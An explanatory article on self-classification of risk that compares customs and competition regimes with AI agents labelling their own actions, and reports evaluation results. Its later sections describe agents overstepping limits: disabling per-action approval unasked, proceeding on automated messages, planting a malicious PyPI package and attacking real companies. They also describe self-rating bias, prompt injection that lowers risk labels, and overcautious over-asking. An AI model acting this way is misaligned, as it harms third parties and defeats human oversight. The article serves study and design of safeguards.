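# Self-classification of risk: what happens when the regulated party chooses its own control tier

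## What is self-classification, and why do regulators allow it?

Self-classification is a regulatory arrangement in which the regulated party assigns its own item or action to a risk category, and the category determines which controls apply. For example, an importer picks the tariff code for a shipment, and an exporter decides whether a product needs a licence. Some AI agents (AI models that act through tools such as a command line or an email account) label the risk of each action before taking it. In each case, the party choosing the category has a stake in the choice, which determines how closely others check the item or action.

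### The parts of a scheme

Every self-classification scheme starts with a set of control tiers, which are risk categories with fixed consequences, such as no check, logging, a licence or human approval. The actor attaches a label, which is a claim about which tier the item belongs in, and the label triggers the controls with little or no further judgement. For example, according to an article on JD Supra, the US tariff code for computer keyboards automatically brings in the communications regulator's requirements. An authority later checks some of the labels against the facts, and a penalty follows if the label was wrong and the actor was careless or dishonest. US customs law follows this pattern. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Reasonable Care*, the importer must classify with reasonable care, the agency then decides the final classification, and carelessness can bring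 delay or a fine.

A self-classification takes effect before anyone checks it. The goods may already be in the shops by the time an auditor looks, so the regulator can recover money and impose penalties but often cannot undo the effects of a wrong classification.

Agent software can have most of the same structure. In OpenHands, a platform for building software agents, the model fills in a risk field when it proposes an action. A policy pauses for the user's approval if the label reaches a threshold, and the software records the decision, but the design includes no penalty for the model if the label is false.

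### Why authorities accept it

The most obvious reason regulators allow self-classification is the number of cases they would otherwise have to classify themselves, as European competition law illustrates. Under a 1962 regulation, companies that wanted an exemption from the ban on restrictive agreements had to notify the agreement to the European Commission, and only the Commission could grant exemptions. By 1967, four years after the system began, 37,450 cases had accumulated, according to the Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). To grant a formal exemption, the Commission had to investigate, publish a notice, consult an advisory committee and publish its decision. By the 1990s, it published both the notice and the decision in eleven languages.

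So officials exempted whole categories of agreement in advance and sent "comfort letters", in which a director told a company that its agreement looked acceptable. By 1999 the Commission was closing over 90% of notifications informally, by letter or by simply filing them. The letters did not bind national courts, so companies did not get the full legal certainty they had sought by notifying. Prior approval had become largely nominal, and the Commission proposed to scrap it, let companies judge their own agreements, and enforce the rules afterwards.

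The new rules came into force on 1 May 2004, and the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* page records a 2025 consultation on revising them. The lawyers Gürer, Duval and Dibbits report that the Commission, in its own evaluation, and most of the stakeholders who took part considered the system a success. The Commission designed the reform and the stakeholders work under it, and their favourable view does not measure how many agreements were wrongly judged.

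Customs authorities moved the same way. The World Customs Organization, in its *Kyoto Convention General Annex Guidelines* (2000), advised them to shift from checking each movement of goods towards audits and self-assessment by traders. It cited growing trade, pressure on staffing and demand for faster clearance.

Firms' knowledge of their own products is a stronger argument for self-classification than the volume of products to classify. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) argue in *Seeking Truth for Power* that the best source on a product's risks is often the firm that the agency regulates. A manufacturer already knows what is in an alloy, for example, while an official would have to test it. But firms volunteer the information that flatters them, and regulators also need the rest. The article opens with a line from a 1950 US Supreme Court opinion about getting information from the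 people best placed to give it, who are also "most interested in not doing so". The party best able to classify a product correctly often has the most to gain from putting it in a low risk tier, and no scheme design can entirely remove that conflict of interest.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, support the case for self-classification with evidence from a related kind of rule. US meat and poultry processors identify their own hazards, choose where in production to control them, and set their own limits. They need no prior approval for the plan, though inspectors can find it inadequate later. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that such rules can work well where firms differ a lot from one another and the authority has trouble measuring results. A central classifier would do badly under those conditions. However, when results are hard to measure, false labels are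 also hard to catch.

Regulators also allow self-classification to avoid delay. Goods that wait for an inspector cost their owner money even when nothing is wrong with them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on trade facilitation, as quoted on the TFA Database's *Post-clearance audit* page, requires members to have audits after clearance in order to speed up the release of goods. OpenHands uses self-classification for a similar reason, though the delay there is measured in seconds. The acting model supplies the label as it writes the action, so the software needs no extra model call.

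Kaplow and Shavell (1994) make the savings argument more formally. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* adds self-reporting to a standard model in which an authority catches offenders only some of the time. Enforcement becomes cheaper because the authority need not detect people who report themselves. Those people also face less risk, because their sanction is known rather than uncertain. The model covers reports made after a harmful act, whereas self-classification happens beforehand, but the first saving still applies. Inspectors need not search for high-risk goods that owners have already declared, so they can spend their time on the rest.

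### Other ways to assign the tier

An independent third party can classify the risk instead of the regulated party. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a supplier's own declaration that a product meets the rules from certification by an outside body. According to the primer, regulators and buyers generally accept a declaration when a faulty product would do little harm, suitable penalties exist, someone can take the product off the market, or some mix of these applies. An AI agent with broad permissions fits these conditions poorly, because nobody can recall a message it has sent and a fine would not deter the model.

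Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest when the firms they assess pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. Under the usual arrangement, 29% of audit reports falsely put a pollution reading below the legal limit, judging by independent repeat measurements. For particulate matter, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

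For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their emissions. The changes were tested as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. It does show that outside assessment under the wrong contract can cost more than self-classification and be little better.

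A fixed list removes most of the firm's judgement from classification. Coglianese and Lazer recount that after the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984, Congress told the US workplace safety agency to list dangerous chemicals. A firm that uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical must follow prescribed safety practices, whatever it thinks of the danger. Lists are quick to apply and hard to dispute, but they cover only the hazards their drafters foresaw.

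Someone must also match the item to an entry, and the default for items that match nothing matters a good deal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters on its *Classify your item* page that an item outside every entry on its control list falls into a residual class that usually needs no licence. OpenHands has the opposite default and asks the user when the risk level is unknown.

Most real systems mix these methods. Exporters, for instance, may classify an item themselves or ask the Bureau for an official classification. The usual principle is that greater perceived risk calls for more independent assessment, as the *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* page states for American product rules. This is sensible but slightly circular, because someone has to judge the risk before anyone knows whether it calls for independent assessment. Under self-classification, the actor makes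 that first judgment.

### How it goes wrong

A wrong label can be too low (under-classification) or too high (over-classification), and the error can have any of several causes, which call for different remedies.

The simplest explanation for a wrong classification is honest error. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that self-classifying takes technical understanding of the item and familiarity with the coding system, and many exporters will lack one or the other. Honest errors should include both too-strict and too-lenient classifications, so a pattern that leans one way suggests another cause. It doesn't prove one, because firms look harder for the mistakes that cost them money, which can make honest errors lopsided too.

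When risk tiers are ambiguous, people can disagree about a classification without either side making an error. The OpenHands documentation defines low risk by "minimal security impact", medium by "moderate" and high by "significant". Two careful people could differ on whether installing a software package from a public repository has minimal or moderate impact. Until someone defines the tiers more precisely, such cases have no correct label, and any error rate for them partly reflects the personal judgment of whoever marked the answers.

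Strategic under-classification means choosing the lower tier because it is cheaper or faster. Outsiders see the label but rarely the motive. A partial exception is the U.S. Court of International Trade case *United States v. Optrex Am., Inc* (2006), in which the government alleged that the importer had disregarded continuous advice to use a different tariff heading. The government cited correspondence between the importer and its lawyers, which it could only get through litigation. The word "strategic" may not fit an AI agent, because training that rewards finished tasks could make a model favor low labels without any plan to mislead.

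Sometimes a third party deceives the classifier. A supplier may lie about what a product contains, leading the importer to mislabel it in good faith. An attacker may plant text in a web page that describes a destructive command as routine maintenance, leading an agent that reads the page to label the command low-risk. Penalizing the classifier helps only to the extent that it makes the classifier check what others tell it. Customs officials encouraged such checks in the *Optrex* dispute by taking the view that relying on a broker or exporter alone may not amount to reasonable care.

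Over-classification is harmful because it delays safe items and uses up reviewers' attention. Similarly, the European Commission complained that the flood of notifications it received had hurt rigorous enforcement. Some companies also sought scrutiny for tactical reasons, notifying their agreements to the Commission to block proceedings in national courts.

### Counting the errors

Two rates describe how well a labeller does. The miss rate is the share of truly high-risk cases that the labeller calls low. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly low-risk cases that it calls high. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are truly high-risk. It labels 20 of those 100 as low, and 198 of the other 9,900 as high.

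| | Labelled high | Labelled low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly low-risk | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 20/100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is 198/9,900, or 2%. Overall accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is (80 + 9,702)/10,000, or about 98%.

The 98% accuracy figure is nearly worthless as a measure of safety, because an agent that labelled every action low-risk would score 99% and miss every dangerous one. When high-risk cases are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how the labeller handles the many easy cases, so anyone reading a claim of high accuracy should always ask about the miss rate.

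When high-risk actions are rare, reviewers also see a higher proportion of false alarms. Here, 80 of the 278 flagged actions (29%) are high-risk. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were high-risk and both rates stayed the same, the agent would flag about 208 actions, of which 8 (4%) would be high-risk. The agent would be labelling no worse than before, but reviewers who find nothing wrong 24 times out of 25 may well start approving actions without reading them.

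Twenty misses are worse than 198 false alarms if each miss does more harm than about ten needless reviews. Missing an action that wipes a company's database clearly does more harm than that, so the agent should flag such actions more readily, even if it raises many more false alarms. Missing a mislabelled crate of garden shears may do less harm than ten reviews.

The 20 missed actions are among the 9,722 that the agent labelled low, about 1 in every 486. Reviewers who look only at flagged actions will never see them and cannot work out the miss rate. If the agent had missed 200 dangerous actions instead of 20, the miss rate would be 71%, but reviewers would still see the same 278 flags, 80 of them correct. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to check actions that the agent labelled low.

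## How does an AI agent classify its own actions?

A coding agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as a shell command or a file edit, the surrounding software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. The software needs a way to decide which calls to run immediately and which to hold for a person to review. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that they handle this decision very differently. The simplest agent had only limits on cost and number of steps, while the most elaborate combined fixed rules, a second model that reviews requests, and isolation by the operating system.

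*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other options, including products that ask the user before every action or follow rules the user has written. Microsoft's agent framework lets the agent itself consult a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. OpenHands also leaves the judgement to the agent, and its public documentation shows what happens to a risk label after the model writes it.

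### From label to decision

Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, split the job between two components. A security analyzer gives each tool call a risk level, and a confirmation policy decides whether that level requires a person's approval. Developers can replace either component without touching the other. With the built-in pair, according to OpenHands' *Security* page, a label takes this route:

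1. The software adds a required field called `security_risk` to every tool that can change something. Read-only tools do not get the field.
2. The model fills the field with LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH in the same output as the command.
3. The software extracts the value and stores it with the action.
4. The analyzer returns the stored value.
5. The confirmation policy compares the value with a threshold, then runs the action or pauses.

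Despite its name, the analyzer in step 4 only looks up a value and gives no second opinion. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* guide is inconsistent about this. One line says the analyzer uses a separate model, while a later passage warns that it "asks the model itself". The OpenHands code reference resolves the inconsistency by showing that the analyzer returns whatever value the acting model set, or UNKNOWN if the model set none.

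A written security policy defines the levels. The software inserts this policy into the model's standing instructions, and operators can rewrite it. The model interprets the definitions, and nothing in the built-in pair checks its interpretation. The table gives the documentation's examples for each level and what happens under the default settings.

| Label | Examples | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
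| LOW | Reading a file, listing a directory, searching | Runs |
| MEDIUM | Editing or creating a file, calling an outside service | Runs |
| HIGH | Deleting a file, system commands, gaining extra privileges | Waits for a person |
| UNKNOWN | Ambiguous commands, or no label at all | Waits for a person |

The software stops for any action rated at or above a threshold, which is HIGH by default. UNKNOWN isn't ranked on the scale from low to high, so it has a separate setting. Operators can lower the threshold to MEDIUM, but the software would then stop for every file edit, and most of a coding agent's work is editing files. Operators also have to turn on both the analyzer and a matching policy, because the analyzer alone doesn't change when the software stops to ask.

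### One command, two labels

The documentation's sample tool call deletes a temporary folder and everything in it:

```
tool:           execute_bash
command:        rm -rf /tmp/cache
security_risk:  HIGH
```

With this label, the analyzer returns HIGH, which meets the policy's threshold, so the agent waits for a person to approve or reject the command. If the person rejects it, the agent can try something safer.

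If the last line said MEDIUM and the command stayed the same, the analyzer would return MEDIUM. That is below the policy's threshold, so the command would run and delete the folder before anyone had seen the command. An investigator could use the event log afterwards, but the owner would already have lost the folder.

A model might reasonably label this command MEDIUM. A cache usually holds copies that programs can rebuild, so deleting one may seem no worse than editing a file. The documentation lists file deletion under HIGH, so MEDIUM would still be under-classification, though probably harmless. But the policy would treat the command the same way if the folder held the only copy of a company's accounts, because it compares labels and never examines the command.

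Under the default settings, only the line between MEDIUM and HIGH matters, because LOW and MEDIUM actions both run. A model that always tells LOW from MEDIUM but sometimes labels a HIGH action MEDIUM could have better overall accuracy and be far more dangerous than a model that constantly confuses LOW with MEDIUM but makes no other mistakes.

Even when the software stops for approval, the reviewer relies partly on the agent's description of the action. In the guide's sample program, the approval prompt shows the model's summary first, if there is one, and a snippet of the action below it. An agent that has misjudged a command may well describe it misleadingly too, without meaning to.

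### Labels from the tool's supplier

The supplier of a tool can also declare the tool's risk in advance. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program called a server offers tools, such as one that searches a mailbox, and the application running the agent is the client. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. A post by the maintainers on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains what the hints mean and gives their default values.

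| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy things as well as add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True |

A client might skip the approval prompt for a tool labelled read-only and show a warning for one labelled destructive. Under the defaults, a tool with no hints gets the riskiest classification, whereas US export control usually allows an unlisted item to be exported without a licence. Many servers supply no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, so the level of caution varies in practice.

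A supplier can lie by having its server declare a tool read-only when the tool deletes files. During the original review, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every declaration a hint and telling clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The reference page Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* states more bluntly that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers.

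That rule only helps if someone has worked out which servers deserve trust. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust any server the user chooses to install. A company that runs its own servers can check their declarations and build rules on them. The maintainers recommend hard controls, such as network restrictions, for anything that needs a guarantee.

An MCP hint describes a tool, while an OpenHands label describes one use of it. The supplier of a file-deletion tool knows that it is destructive but cannot know whether a particular file is disposable or contains the payroll. The agent may know that, but it has to rely on the supplier's description of what the tool does. OpenHands uses both kinds of knowledge because its security system also checks MCP hints.

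### Models trained to ask first

Some developers train the model to stop and ask instead of giving each action an explicit label. The model still classifies each action, but only through its behavior. Asking puts the action in a tier that requires approval, and continuing puts it in one that doesn't.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports direct measurements of how an AI agent classifies its own actions. OpenAI trained the agent, which could browse the web and use a terminal, to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the world, such as buying something or sending an email. It asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. Two versions of OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, Operator, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. The new agent scored higher on critical actions, with 100.0% for financial transactions, 100.0% for changes to permissions and 99.9% for high-stakes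 messages.

The 91.0% means the agent missed 9% of cases, though OpenAI believes the true confirmation rate is higher because the test had faults. The near-perfect scores are for actions that are easy to recognise, such as purchases. It may be less clear whether a form submission or a calendar change needs approval. The card gives no false-alarm rate, so the figures don't show how often the agent interrupted people unnecessarily.

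Those figures date from July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures outcomes instead of confirmations. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, and gave them tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy that told the model when to pause for approval. The table shows how often the models caused an unintended outcome.

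| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Written tier definitions helped the older model, Sol, a lot, especially with transactions. Astra was already careful without them and improved little, and its rate of data leaks did not fall. These results measure bad outcomes, which a model can avoid by choosing a safer route as well as by requesting confirmation, so they are not confirmation rates. They suggest that Sol's errors came partly from not having the tiers defined, which an operator can fix with a page of instructions.

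Asking for permission is useful only if the agent waits for the answer. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its private reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. OpenHands handles this better because its software enforces the pause when the label requires one. A model that has only been trained to pause must both classify the action correctly and wait without being forced to.

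An agent may also be able to change the approval settings. In a simulation of Astra's use inside OpenAI, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing code tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available action across its connected systems and turned off per-action approval, without asking first. Behaviour at that level of severity or above was rare, with 34 flags in 54,218 tasks. But approval settings control all later actions, so a change to them belongs in the highest tier however the agent classifies it.

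Training can also make a model ask too often. OpenAI tells developers that Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. Users can tell the model to ask less.

### What the actor knows and what it misses

Self-rating avoids a separate model call for every action. Wang and colleagues put a typical call at 1 to 30 seconds, and the 433 coding sessions in their sample averaged 92 logged events. If about half of those events were actions, separate calls would add between 46 seconds and 23 minutes to an average session. The delay would probably be towards the lower end, because a risk label is short, but users would notice it.

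The acting model also has the most context. If the next command runs a script called `cleanup`, a filter that receives only the command has almost no information about what the script does. The agent may have written the script a minute earlier, and its context includes the user's request and what it has found in the folder.

An agent's beliefs about its situation shape both the action it chooses and the risk label it gives that action. If it mistakes a live customer database for a test copy, overwriting the records will seem sensible and MEDIUM will seem like the right label. The label is therefore most likely to be wrong for the actions that most need a check.

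Two labellers with the same miss rate can offer very different protection, because the rate doesn't show whether the actions an agent mislabels are also the ones it misunderstood. Suppose an agent labels 80 of its 100 high-risk actions correctly and misses 20. If it misunderstood those 20, they are probably also the ones that do the damage, since it understood the other 80 and may have had good reasons for them. A separate reviewer with the same 20% miss rate, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, would catch about 16 of the 20. How often real models choose the wrong label has to be measured.

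Tier definitions can reduce the problem. OpenHands lists file deletion under HIGH regardless of the file's importance, so an agent that wrongly thinks a file is worthless should still label its deletion HIGH. The drawback is that deleting any temporary folder also triggers a prompt. A definition based on consequences would produce fewer prompts, but it would depend on the agent's judgement of those consequences, which may be wrong.

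Text that the agent reads can also change the risk labels it assigns. In one OpenHands sample program, the user requests a harmless command that prints "hello world" and adds, in capitals, that the model should mark it as high-risk. The demonstration works only if the model follows the user's wording over its own assessment of the command. A user is entitled to ask for extra caution, but an attacker can use the same method to lower a risk label by planting instructions in a web page or email.

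Newer models resist planted instructions better. On 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The tests measured harmful actions, not false labels, but the planted text reaches both the part of the model that chooses the action and the part that rates it. Importers are less exposed because a supplier who lies about a product's contents can make its tariff code wrong, but does not normally gain control of the importer's purchasing.

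OpenHands' developers acknowledge that the model "can be manipulated", and they offer analyzers that check commands against fixed patterns and rules without using a model. An operator can combine these with the agent's self-rating, and the software then uses the highest risk level that any of them returns. The agent's label can therefore raise the tier but cannot lower one that a rule has set. According to the OpenHands guide, the rules are not guaranteed to stop threats that their writers did not anticipate, so the operator may have only the agent's own label to rely on for those.

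A series of low-risk actions can add up to a high risk. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Such an agent might open a private file, read a web page and call an outside service. Going by OpenHands' examples, the labels would be LOW, LOW and MEDIUM, and all three actions would run, even though together they create the conditions for data theft. Supplier hints also miss this combined risk. According to the Model Context Protocol post, whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on which other tools the agent has.

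The post discusses a remedy in which the client tracks whether the agent has read untrusted content. Once it has, the client treats the whole session as tainted and requires approval for actions it would otherwise allow. Proposals for the extra labels this would need were still open in March 2026. A self-rating agent could do some of this already, because the session history is in its context when it writes each label. But OpenHands defines its risk levels by the kind of action, so a model that follows the definitions faithfully will label the last step MEDIUM.

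## How accurately do AI agents rate the risk of what they do?

An agent can label an action correctly only if its model recognises the danger in context. Language models are very good at answering general questions about danger, but they are noticeably worse at spotting the same danger in an actual sequence of commands, and often worse still when they wrote the commands themselves.

### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

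Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured the gap between what agents know about risk in general and what they do. They used ToolEmu, a test environment where one language model acts as the agent and another simulates its tools, so the agent's actions can't damage anything real. Several agents attempted its 144 tasks, producing 934 records of their actions, called trajectories. A screening model flagged 524 as containing a risky action. After removing near-duplicates and checking the rest by hand, they kept 328.

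In one scenario, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers turned each trajectory into three tests:

- Knowledge: the model reads a short, abstract description of the situation and the action, and answers whether the action is risky.
- Identification: the model reads the trajectory itself, with the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results, and answers whether it is risky.
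- Execution: the model takes over just before the risky action and continues the task. It passes only if an evaluator model gives its actions the top safety score, 3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
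| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

The identification column comes closest to measuring labelling. The average score of 78.2% means that models missed about one risky trajectory in five. Every trajectory was risky, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. The drop from the near-perfect knowledge scores probably comes from the concrete detail in the identification test. A readiness to say yes when asked about danger may partly explain the knowledge scores, but the identification test invites the same answer.

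The execution scores make the agents look less safe than they are, because the researchers selected situations in which some agent had already gone wrong and counted anything below the top safety score as a failure. In the original runs, before this selection, the screening model found no risky action in 410 of 934 trajectories (44%).

The execution test also didn't include any question about risk. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 18.3% to 55.2% and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6% to 69.2%, though Llama 3.1 70B reached only 16.5%. They then had a second copy of the same model criticise each proposed action, using an abstract description of the situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 79.6% and Llama 45.4%. Evidently the execution test did not bring out all of the models' knowledge of risk. A required risk field should bring out some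 of the rest, because the model has to rate the risk at every step.

All nine models are now old. Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and the gap between its identification and execution scores (a rank correlation of −0.06, where 0 means none). They concluded that more capable models might not close the gap.

Later results on the same 144 tasks only partly support this. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a basic prompt with no safety advice. GPT-5 averaged 1.78 out of 3 for safety, twice GPT-4o's 0.89, and was also more helpful. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1.01, barely above the 0.88 of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

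Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested 19 models that anyone can download on the ToolEmu tasks, and all 19 still scored poorly on safety. Frontier models have improved faster, judging by the drop in unintended outcomes from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's simulated workplaces. These newer tests all score what models do, and a model can become more careful without getting better at labelling the risk of its actions.

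### Rating one's own work

An agent that labels a command it has just written is in a different position from a model that reads someone else's trajectory. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) isolated this difference by holding an action fixed and changing only whether it appeared to be the model's own. The paper tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

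A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the model. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- Baseline: the action appears in a user's turn in a new conversation, and the model rates it.
- Previous turn: the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model writes the action and rates it in a single response.

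The models mostly gave scores from 0 to 10. They rated patches (small code changes) for real software faults, and insecure patches they had written after reading malicious comments in the code. They also rated actions in simulated computer tasks, such as handling scam emails, and in a scenario where an agent could leak confidential documents.

For the software faults, an automatic test suite showed whether each patch worked. Khullar and colleagues compared the ratings with those results using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5.

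Models' ratings of their own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. This means the ratings put about 1 pair of patches in 100 in the wrong order in the baseline, and about 11 in 100 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

Most of the change came from broken patches, whose ratings rose much more than those of working ones. Suppose a developer accepts any patch rated 7 or higher. If working patches stay at 9 while some broken ones rise from 5 to 7, the developer ships those broken patches too and sees nothing unusual in the ratings of the working ones.

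In one setting with security holes, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as their own. How much this matters depends on the base rate, since a rise from 1% to 5% would matter much less than one from 15% to 75%. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

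Telling a model in a new conversation that it wrote the patch made little difference. The average rating usually moved by less than half a point whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the action was in the model's own part of the conversation. The researchers also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

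OpenHands resembles the same-turn arrangement, which had the lowest AUROC, because its model writes the label in the same output as the command. The match is imperfect, since OpenHands uses three levels instead of a score and its agents work through long sessions, which Khullar and colleagues did not study. Their remedy is to copy the action and its history into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This is easy to build but requires the extra model call that self-rating is meant to avoid.

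### Why ordinary tests overstate accuracy

Developers usually test a risk rater on a fixed set of actions with known answers, which is easy to reuse and allows fair comparisons between models. However, people or other models produced most of these actions, and self-attribution bias is much weaker for those. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches written by GPT-5, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the two arrangements that presented the patches as Claude's own. Across pairs of models, inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model rated its own work.

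A developer could run a fixed test, see excellent results, and use them to choose a threshold for approval. Once the agent starts rating its own actions, its ratings of the bad ones gradually rise and more of them pass. Rerunning the fixed test would not reveal this, because it would give the same excellent results.

The dangerous commands an agent proposes are also an unusual sample. If the agent drops the commands it recognises as dangerous, the dangerous ones that remain are mostly those it failed to recognise. Other agents' mistakes include many that this agent would have spotted. Tang and colleagues' identification test has both weaknesses, since the models read the trajectories as outsiders. Its 21.8% miss rate therefore probably underestimates how often the same models would mislabel their own risky actions.

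In a fair test, the agent produces its own actions and labels their risk in the product's exact format, and evaluators compare those labels with independent judgements. This requires new judgements for every model, which is presumably why fixed collections of actions remain popular.

### Getting the facts wrong

The right tier often depends on facts about the outside world, such as whether a system is real or whether its owner has agreed to a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which players attack a fictional target to retrieve a secret. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

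These models had to decide whether each step was a legitimate part of the exercise. None of them was filling in a risk field, but a risk label would have depended on the same facts.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python packages. This is a normal move in a simulation, but in the real world it is an attack on strangers. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

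Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real for only 1% of actions, described the outputs as part of a simulation for 72%, and ignored the question for 27%. The comparison is a little unfair because researchers asked the copies whether the system was real, but nobody asked the model during its run.

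A second case largely removes that objection. An internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (units of text roughly the size of a short word) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy judged 66% of the same items to be real. The model concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, then attacked a neighbouring company's systems.

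Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the name matched and the site was reachable. When researchers replayed key moments, the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of runs. Its behaviour hardly changed when they added a record showing a long-established business. A banner stating that the model had no permission cut the share of replays in which it acted against the site from 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A risk field recording only whether the target was real would have been filled in correctly without showing that the model lacked permission.

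An agent's risk rating can also depend on when it is asked. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on the PyPI plan, around action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model would have rated the risk much more accurately when it chose the plan than when it uploaded the package.

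Even a correct belief did not always change what Mythos 5 did. In one replay, researchers added evidence that the target was real, and the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without the evidence. Software that enforces a pause could have helped by stopping the model when it said the target might be real.

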